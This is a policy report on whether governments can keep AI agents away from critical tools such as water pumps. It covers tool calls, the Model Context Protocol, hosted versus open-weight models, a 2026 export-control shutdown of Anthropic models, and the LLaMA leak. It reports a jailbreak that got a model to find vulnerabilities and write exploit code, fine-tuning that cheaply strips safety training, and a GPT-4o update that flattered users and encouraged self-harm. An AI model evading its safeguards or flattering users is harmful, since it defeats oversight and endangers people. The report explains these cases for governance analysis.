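# Whether governments can prevent AI systems from being connected to critical tools once they are released

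## How is an AI model connected to a tool, and where could the connection be stopped?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, which engineers call inference. On its own, a model can do little more than answer a question or draft a letter. It acts on the world only when someone links its output to a tool, meaning any program, service or machine that the model can read from or operate, such as an email account or a pump.

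A connection is the software and permissions that link an AI model to a tool. Many connections only let a model search the web or edit a file. Governments worry about connections to critical tools, whose misuse or failure could do serious harm, such as grid controls, payment systems, weapons and machines that synthesise DNA. To keep models away from these tools, a government has to find someone who can refuse or cut the connection, and who that could be depends on how the connection works.

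### What happens in a tool call

Suppose a water company wants a model to adjust its pumps overnight. An engineer at the company writes a short description of the tool: a name, a sentence on what it does, and the inputs it accepts. The company's own program sends this description to the model, along with an instruction (keep the hill tank at least half full, use as little electricity as possible) and the latest readings. The model's output is then a structured request, a line of text in a fixed format that ordinary software can read:

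`{"name": "set_pump_speed", "arguments": {"pump": "P3", "speed_percent": 70}}`

The pump has not changed speed yet. The company's program reads the line, checks it if the engineer included a check, and translates it into a command for the pump's controller, which speeds up the pump. The program then adds the outcome (pump 3 at 70 percent, tank rising) to the text and runs the model again, and the model produces either another request or a closing answer. A model that runs in a loop like this, taking many steps towards a goal, is an agent. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that agents work with little or no human oversight. Much of their appeal to a company is that it doesn't have to pay someone to watch the pumps overnight.

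Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own"; the customer's code runs the tools. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the same arrangement for its Bedrock service. Both companies run the code for some tools on their own servers, as Anthropic does for web search. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic involves tools that customers define and run themselves.

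The code that connects a model to a tool belongs to the operator, the organisation or person that sets up the connection and runs the resulting system. Anthropic's model receives a description of the tool and the result of each call, but never the code in between. The developer may therefore not know that its model is connected to a pump, for example.

The code is also general. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of adapters, all with the same basic structure, that let an AI assistant read from and write to industrial equipment over three common protocols (Modbus, MQTT and OPC UA). In tests on simulated equipment, all 480 runs under normal conditions succeeded. A script sent the requests instead of a live model, so the result is evidence that the adapters work but not that a model would run a plant well. The assistant is given the same tools whether the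 adapter connects to a simulator or a real controller, so a developer reading its requests would presumably see the same text in both cases.

A model could plausibly be given some control over a water network too. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model read event schedules and weather reports and set targets, such as the expected demand in each zone, while a separate optimiser turned the targets into pump speeds and valve positions. The researchers chose not to let the language model set the pumps directly because, they argue, it might propose unsafe or physically impossible actions and is too slow for real-time control. On a simulated network of 97 nodes, the version with six-hour forecasts used 71 percent less energy than the same kind of optimiser without the language model. However, its violation rate for the minimum pressure limit was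 about 15 percent, which would be unacceptable in a real town. The two-level design still counts as a connection in this report, because the model's output indirectly changes the pump settings.

Without a common format, an operator would have to write new connecting code for each pairing of application and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides that format, which the project's introduction compares to a USB-C port. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024 and gave it to an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation, about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). A small program called an MCP server sits in front of a tool and describes it in the standard format. The application that runs the model gets this description from the server, passes it to the model, and sends the model's requests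 back to the server. Any compatible agent can then use the tool. The first design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that servers should be extremely easy to build. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, counted about 177,000 public tools, and the project's July release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits.

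The US National Security Agency calls MCP the de facto standard, but MCP does not prevent anyone from connecting a model to a tool. Authorisation is optional, as NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) points out, and the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. An operator can also connect a model without MCP by writing the few pieces of code that the pump example needs.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

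What a developer can do about a connection after release depends mostly on where the model's weights are stored. A hosted model stays on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. The water company's program reaches it over the internet through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers, so every tank reading and every request to change a pump speed passes through those computers.

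*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that the host can monitor use, limit the number of requests, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. But the host cannot easily judge the requests it sees. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) points out that the provider knows the model best but does not always know the customer's local rules and contracts, or how much damage a particular act could do. For example, a request to run pump 3 at 70 percent is routine on most nights but a serious mistake when a crew has the pipe open, and the host cannot know about the crew unless the operator mentions it in the text.

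The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and change them. People usually change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further. This can add abilities but also remove safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models come with "no undo button". Toh and Jain find that the developer loses each of the host's powers over every downloaded copy. Somebody else can put the copy inside an agent with tools without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. If the water company runs such a copy on its own computers, the tank readings stay on site.

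*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defends open release but makes much the same point as its critics. It notes that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, and that a safety update works only where the people running the copies choose to install it. Several employees of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, helped write the paper. It supports open release because outsiders can inspect the model, defenders can adapt it, and users can keep sensitive data on their own premises. Keeping the data there also prevents the developer from seeing how the model is used.

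They also write that even a host's view of what its customers do with a model "remains narrow". A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then offered broader access and an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Even when the weights are public, not everyone can run them, because the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise. Many users will rent computing power from a cloud company, which may then have some of a host's control over them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access as a spectrum for similar reasons, though at the far end, once users have the weights, the developer can neither rescind access nor monitor use.

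### Six points of control

A point of control is a place in the chain from developer to tool where someone can refuse, revoke or monitor a connection. The chain from the developer to the pump has six such points.

1. The developer or host can turn away a customer, close an account, withdraw the model, and read the requests that pass through its computers. A developer that publishes weights keeps one decision, which is whether and when to publish.
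2. A distributor of weights, such as the website Hugging Face, can take a model down or limit downloads to approved users, and it can see downloads from its own site. It cannot reach a copy on somebody else's disk.
3. Suppliers of computing power can refuse to sell chips or to rent out time on them, and a cloud company can also cut off a customer it already has. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, takes up an argument by Heim and colleagues that such companies can act as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers for a regulator.
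4. Whoever runs the connecting software can decide which tools an agent reaches. An MCP request sent over the web now has to carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway (a program that traffic passes through on its way to the tool) can block that tool without reading the rest. The specification in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call, but this is advice, and an application can leave it out.
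5. The tool owner can withhold access entirely, offer readings but no commands, cap the values it accepts, and log what arrives. An MCP server may show each caller only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, and the adapters that Xavier and colleagues built have a setting that disables writing.
6. The operator answers to the law, so a government can forbid a connection, require approval for it, inspect the premises and punish a breach. The EU's AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, separates providers of models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. The water company would be a deployer, and probably a system provider too if it built the system itself.

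Some of these controls are weaker than they sound. For example, the Modbus adapter in *IndustriConnect* rejects any number outside the range 0 to 65,535. This ensures that the number fits in the controller's memory, but not that the pump can withstand the speed. Someone who knows the pump has to set that limit.

Not every chain contains six separate parties. The water company owns its pumps, so it is both tool owner and operator, and no separate owner can refuse it access. With a payment network or a DNA synthesis firm, the owner and operator are usually different, and the owner can refuse an operator it doesn't know. The form of release also changes the chain. If the company uses a hosted model, every request passes through the host, which can block it. If the company downloaded the weights last year onto machines it already owned, the developer, the distributor and the chip supplier can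 no longer stop the connection. It can then be stopped only through the company's own software, its pumps or the law.

### Four aims

Whether anyone in this chain can prevent a connection depends on what a government means by "prevent". The most demanding aim is to stop everyone, everywhere, from connecting a model to a critical tool. That aim fails if even one criminal group or foreign military succeeds, so a restriction has to work against skilled, well-funded people who do not intend to obey it.

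Stopping law-abiding operators requires much less. The water company could lose its licence and its directors could be taken to court, so a clear prohibition might be enough to stop it from connecting the model to the pump, even if nothing physically prevents it. Evidence that a control would stop law-abiding operators is weak evidence that it would stop everyone. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules at the point of use, and found that fifteen already rest on technology that a major provider has in production. However, this readiness holds only against a cooperative deployer and a user of low to medium capability. None of the twenty rates as adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second rater checked only seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five, so the figure of fifteen is approximate.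 The ratings also rest on evidence from commercial providers, which leaves out much of what people do with downloaded models.

A government may instead want to delay the connection. A restriction that everybody eventually gets round can still be worth imposing if utilities use the extra months to fix their weak points, but it achieves very little if they don't. The delay runs from the date when an operator could first have made the connection without the restriction, and that date is often a guess.

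Detecting and undoing means finding and cutting connections before the damage spreads, on the assumption that some will happen anyway. How well this works depends on the tool. The water company can put pump 3 back to its old speed in seconds, provided somebody notices and the staff still know how to run the network by hand. A payment is harder to take back, and AISI found that many of the payment tools for agents deal in cryptocurrency, where a transfer may be irreversible. Noticing a problem also depends on records of what the agent did, and according to the NSA, many MCP implementations log little or no data.

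## Can a government switch off a model that its developer hosts?

A government that wants to cut people off from a hosted model has to compel only one company, and if that company is in its own country, a letter may be enough. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny foreigners access to its two newest models. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both off for everyone, and Fable 5, the public one, stayed off for more than two weeks. So a government can get a hosted model switched off, at least when the host is subject to its law. It is much less clear whether this is a useful way to keep AI away from a power grid or a pump.

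### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to defend software against attack.

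At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export either model to any country or transfer it to any "foreign person", according to the passage printed in NewsTimes (2026). That term covered a customer in Frankfurt, a German student in Boston, and any Anthropic engineer without US citizenship or permanent residence. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

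The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening and left its other models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the shutdown as the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, or way round the model's safeguards, for Fable 5, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls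 on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a more specific worry about a group linked to China, but cites only anonymous sources for it.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort against what Sacks called a working cyber weapon. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers export controls. In July, members of Congress asked him about press reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He would not confirm the reports and said the decision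 rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic replied that the technique was ordinary. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and the flaws it found were few, minor and already known. When Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order denied attackers nothing that they could not readily get from other models.

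Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted this result, but nearly all the technical detail favors the company. Lutnick's letter did not describe the flaw, and officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of it before it shut the models down. That weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

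Anthropic also objected to the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute, with a transparent procedure based on technical facts. It also warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to all developers, stop nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in use has some jailbreak. Kessler confirmed part of the complaint, saying that no other department had reviewed the letter because a letter of this type, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from State, Defense and Energy.

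### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, after Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on 26 June for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which reserves the right to change the list "at any time".

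The model with fewer safeguards came back sooner, but the government knew who would be using it. Almost anyone could use Fable 5, so the government had to rely on that model's safeguards.

Four days later Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the terms from a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised designated agencies access to its most capable models before release, along with staff and computing power for their tests.

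By then it had trained a new safeguard against the technique in the Amazon report. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their view of the old safeguards is surprising because the same department had treated them as inadequate on 12 June.

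Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, starting with the products that Anthropic runs itself. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those companies to reconnect it, which Anthropic promised would happen "as quickly as possible". Within hours of the return, a tester at Classmethod, a Japanese firm that resells Anthropic's models, tried Amazon's cloud. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), requests through a US route succeeded, but those through the worldwide route failed, and another interface reported that the model did not exist in all five regions tried. This was one person's early test, and the other clouds followed soon after. Still, Anthropic turned the models off in one evening, while the return was slower and less even.

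### Is remote access an export?

Lutnick's order rested on export law, which Congress wrote mainly for things that leave the country. A hosted model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. The main legal dispute about the case is whether Anthropic exports anything when, for example, a customer in Frankfurt sends text to the model and receives text back.

American export rules cover technology as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment required for a new regulation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein writes that June 2026 was the first time the government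 enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two grounds Lutnick cited: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence users. The regulation is a poor match for Lutnick's licence requirement, because it concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, while the requirement applied to every foreign person.

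The argument then depends on what Anthropic was said to be exporting. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit best, since they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the host's servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary users. It would mostly restrict Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who would have to fix the safeguards. The next section covers whether export law can still reach weights that a developer has already published.

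Commerce might instead treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, and working attack code might meet that definition. But in his letter, Lutnick named the two models and did not mention their answers or specify which controlled items those answers would help anyone build.

That leaves access to the running model, which the order cut off. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export as long as the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and Mayer Brown found them still on the bureau's website in June.

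Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two points against Commerce. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and a person can hardly read, even though a determined engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

Commerce's strongest argument would be that access to a model is a kind of release, because enough access can yield something like a copy. In distillation, for example, someone sends a model a massive number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted Claude's abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would work in court, since people can also work back from object code to source code, yet the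 rules exempt object code.

Congress has been considering a more direct answer, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this authority today. That seems fair, though legislators sometimes also pass a law to remove a doubt. Sanctions law is another possible route, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. However, the statute behind most sanctions forbids controls on "informational materials", which a model's answers may well be. Rozenshtein views the government's position more favorably than the Harvard Law Review does and calls the legal framework for the order plausible on its face.

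No court has ruled on whether Commerce had the power to do this. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after access was restored, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The legal basis is therefore still uncertain, and Commerce could send another letter at any time. The uncertainty may not matter much in practice, because a company that faces criminal penalties will usually comply before challenging the order, and a shutdown of two or three weeks would end before most judges ruled.

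### Who decides who gets access

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had signed a gentler executive order. It asked agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It also stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of new models. Later events make it hard to tell how voluntary the scheme is.

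When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked it to begin with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the government's first such request before a launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The source also said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic shut down its models, so the request was probably not just a result of that shutdown.

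OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* reported roughly 20 approved customers. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

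Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that all this amounts to licensing without a statute. The Center, a think tank, is a harsh critic of the administration, but Kessler's testimony supports it on this point. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that had watched Anthropic lose its best product overnight would be unlikely to wait for a formal order before cooperating.

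Reports in July went further. Quartz (2026), citing the broadcaster CNBC, described a new programme, Gold Eagle, in which a central government body would decide which partners may join a model's early release. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that this would cover the partner lists of Project Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. A White House official denied the reports and said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The reports rely on anonymous sources, so they are weaker evidence than the GPT-5.6 case, where OpenAI confirmed the government's request.

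The written rules have not settled the matter, because hardly anyone outside the government and the companies has seen them. Fortune (2026) reported in early August that the White House would show its review framework only to companies that might take part. The White House still had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* by Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's critique. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, so it covers only models that a host can withhold.

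On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to turn them into binding rules. These commitments concern how a developer runs its own business, so a company could keep all of them while its customers connected its models to whatever they liked.

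### Why the switch is a poor fit for connections

In 2026, officials controlled access to a capable model through the company hosting it. They were worried about hacking and said little about what legitimate customers had connected the model to. A government worried about something else, such as utilities letting AI agents run their pumps, would find the same control awkward to use.

Switching off a hosted model cuts off all its users, whatever they use it for. On the evening of 12 June, a utility with Fable 5 in its control room would have lost access at the same moment as a student using it to check an essay. But Anthropic's older models were still running, so an engineer could have changed the model's name in the utility's program and sent the same pump readings to Opus 4.8, leaving the pump and the rest of the connecting software unchanged. To keep AI away from the pump through the host,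 a government would have to get the utility itself cut off, then make sure that no other host accepted it as a customer.

The host would first have to know that the utility had connected a pump, but it sees only the text that the operator sends, which can look the same for a real pump and a simulated one. The host might guess from a long run of plausible tank levels that the water network was real, but a customer who wanted to hide the pump could give it a vaguer name.

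Jurisdiction also limits this power. Commerce could switch off Fable 5 in Frankfurt because Anthropic is an American company. The German government could presumably forbid Anthropic to sell in Germany, but it could not have kept the model on when Washington wanted it off. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and concluded that the EU needs its own AI, according to Sobhan. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) also described frontier models as new instruments of American influence over allies. Each country that builds or adopts a model hosted outside the United States will make the American switch a little less useful. Commerce has no comparable power over a host in China, and by July the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had a model, Kimi K3, that came close to Fable 5 in tests. A later section covers how quickly such substitutes arrive.

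The people who lost access in June were mostly law-abiding. CEPA, a think tank, wrote that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had hurt the people who defend against them. Legion, a legal software firm, had to do without a product it was building on. A criminal who lost access would have moved to another model that, on Anthropic's evidence, could do the same work. The switch is therefore very effective at stopping law-abiding operators from connecting the model to critical tools, but it also stops them from using the model for anything else.

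Switching off a hosted model makes more sense as an emergency measure. Suppose Fable 5 had turned out to misread pressure gauges in some rare and dangerous way at every plant that used it. A government could have had every hosted copy switched off the same day, faster than inspectors could visit the plants one by one. It would have had to accept that some plants might not be ready to run without the model.

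### Identity checks, usage policies and bans

A host also has more targeted controls, which a government could require it to use instead of shutting the model down. These apply to individual customers or requests, so they avoid some of the damage done in June. Evidence of how well they work is patchy.

Identity checks failed their one large test in this case. Lutnick's order depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic could not establish at short notice. Checks were manageable for the Mythos 5 list, partly because it had only about a hundred organisations and partly because Lutnick exempted their foreign employees, so nobody had to verify each employee's nationality. Law firms have since told clients to prepare for more such demands. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether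 they need internal controls on the nationality of users.

A host that had months to prepare might do better than Anthropic did in an evening. But this kind of check only establishes who the customer is, so a water company would pass easily, whatever it planned to connect to the model. The check could still be useful if the government told the host to refuse certain tools to anyone without a permit, because the host would know whose permit to look for.

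Usage policies are the rules that a customer accepts along with the service, and they can directly restrict which tools a model is connected to. In the best-known test of such a policy, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and it held to that rule even though the Pentagon put the company on a national security blacklist (discussed in a later section). The military was open about what it wanted, but if a customer keeps quiet about a forbidden use, the host has to discover it before it can enforce the rule.

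A host needs records to notice a forbidden connection. Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks and shut down attacks, and it admits that the change has real drawbacks with customers. It has since created a standing category for models with such conditions, called "Covered Models". AWS (2026) writes that Fable 5.1, a later version, is in this category, which carries extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever a cloud company offers the model. AWS and Anthropic have also built a service that will let eligible customers use these models while their data stays in a cloud environment that the customers control. This will suit a utility with confidential plant data, but the host's ability to notice a forbidden connection will depend on how much it can still inspect.

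The only measured results concern classifiers, smaller AI systems that read each exchange as it happens and block the ones that look harmful. A classifier can wrongly block a harmless request or let a harmful one through, and the host has to decide which mistake is worse. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who found a small gap would usually reach only harmless material. After the Amazon report, it trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. The new classifier also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often.

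The 99 percent figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about and had trained against. The company says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. By 30 June, no one had found a universal jailbreak (a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) for Fable 5.

Unlicensed pump control would be harder for a classifier to detect than hacking. A request to attack a bank's servers looks suspicious from the text alone, but a request to run pump 3 at 70 percent looks the same whether it comes from a licensed operator, an unlicensed one or a student with a simulator. A host could block all three, which would at least stop honest operators from using its model this way. To allow only the licensed operator, the host would have to combine the classifier with an identity check and a list of permits, which some agency would have to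 maintain.

When a host catches a customer breaking the rules, it can close the account. Anthropic's posts about Fable 5 describe monitoring meant to detect and shut down attacks, but include no figures on how much misuse it catches or how many banned customers return under another name. The complaints about distillation suggest that the gaps in monitoring are large. Copying a model's abilities takes a massive number of questions, so if DeepSeek succeeded, its accounts presumably ran for some time before anybody closed them. A water company that connects a model to a pump sends far less traffic, which may not look unusual. If the host bans the company anyway, the company can apply to a rival host or download a model whose weights are public, which it can run without an account.

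## Can a government stop people using a model whose weights are public?

A government can make it harder to switch from a hosted model to a downloaded one. It can forbid the download, pressure the websites that offer the weights and the cloud providers that run them, and fine companies that disobey. These measures should work fairly well against businesses with something to lose. But they do little about copies that people already have, and nobody has found a way to recall those. A government has the most control before the weights are released, but only over developers subject to its law.

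### What a developer loses by publishing

A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, refuse requests, update the model and withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses these powers over the copies people download, because the weights are just files. Each copy works exactly as well as the original, even on a computer with no internet connection, and its user can change it.

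*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate how a developer loses the ability to withdraw a model once its weights are public. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from the website Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

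If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of 12 June would have achieved very little. Anthropic could have taken down its download page that evening, but everyone who already had the weights could have kept using them.

A hosted model also has safeguards outside the weights, such as the classifiers that blocked hacking requests to Fable 5. A developer can publish programs like these alongside an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch them off. Only safeguards trained into the weights necessarily come with a copy.

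### Can safeguards survive modification?

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, but fine-tuning can undo that training cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200 of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the safeguards could be removed within minutes, despite techniques meant to prevent tampering. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant training can at most make the work too laborious for many people.

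A more promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, since users cannot easily extract information that a model never learned. Several teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons this way. Filtering out a whole field of science seems to give fairly durable protection, but filtering out a narrow topic or examples of bad behaviour does not. One team tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Another team's filter used less than 1 percent of the training compute but also removed many harmless documents. Nobody yet knows whether the method can work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

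Filtering might therefore help if a government is worried about DNA synthesis, because a model that knows little virology would be less useful to someone planning an attack. It would not help with the pump, because a model runs a pump the same way it books a meeting or searches the web, by producing a short request in a fixed format. Removing this ability would remove most of the reason to use the model as an agent. The developer could instead train the model to refuse requests about pumps, but the water company could fine-tune the refusal away.

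Government tests of a model before release are also less useful if people can modify the model afterwards. Toh and Jain argue that the results do not carry over to altered versions, and nobody has to test those before using them. A regulator might approve the original and never see the version that the water company runs.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Model weights are hard to recall once they have spread. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and tried to limit the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights publicly, and they spread through file-sharing networks.

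Meta sent takedown requests. One was a copyright notice to the code-sharing website GitHub, which removed a program that helped people download the weights. By then many people had the weights, and a programmer had got the smallest model to run on a laptop. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June to ask how it had assessed the risk of a leak. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

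This was a limited test of what a government could do. Meta relied on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, since a computer calculates them rather than a person. Few people feared prison for keeping a copy. A criminal ban would have frightened more people, but the police would still have had to find the copies.

The leak shows that hosting companies can make a model's weights harder to find but cannot stop them from spreading. GitHub and Hugging Face have staff and lawyers, so they can respond to a takedown request within days and remove a model from the places where most people would look for it. A file-sharing network has no company in charge that could do the same, and anyone who has the files can also hand them over on a disk.

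### Can a licence forbid the connection?

A developer that publishes weights can attach conditions to their use. Llama 2's acceptable use policy forbids military uses, illegal weapons and the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Under this policy, a water company may use Llama 2 to draft letters to customers but not to run its pumps. A government worried about AI controlling critical tools might write a similar rule.

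Meta cannot see whether anyone follows the policy. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research body. They had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and against its policy. It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered given how much China was spending on AI.

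Meta may be right about that, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. But the licence had not stopped the researchers from using Llama and publishing a paper on it. A few days after the report, without a government order, Meta announced a large exception to its military restriction, making Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors.

A licence matters more to a company that Meta could sue. Lawyers for a water company in Ohio, for example, would probably tell it to obey the policy or choose a different model. A less restrictive model would be easy to find. According to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026), the Chinese company Alibaba published its Qwen3.8-27B model in August under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software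 for.

A government could require developers to put a clause like Meta's in every licence, but developers in other countries could ignore the requirement. Within its own borders, the government could impose the same restriction by banning people from connecting AI systems to critical tools, without depending on a private company to sue.

### What export law leaves out

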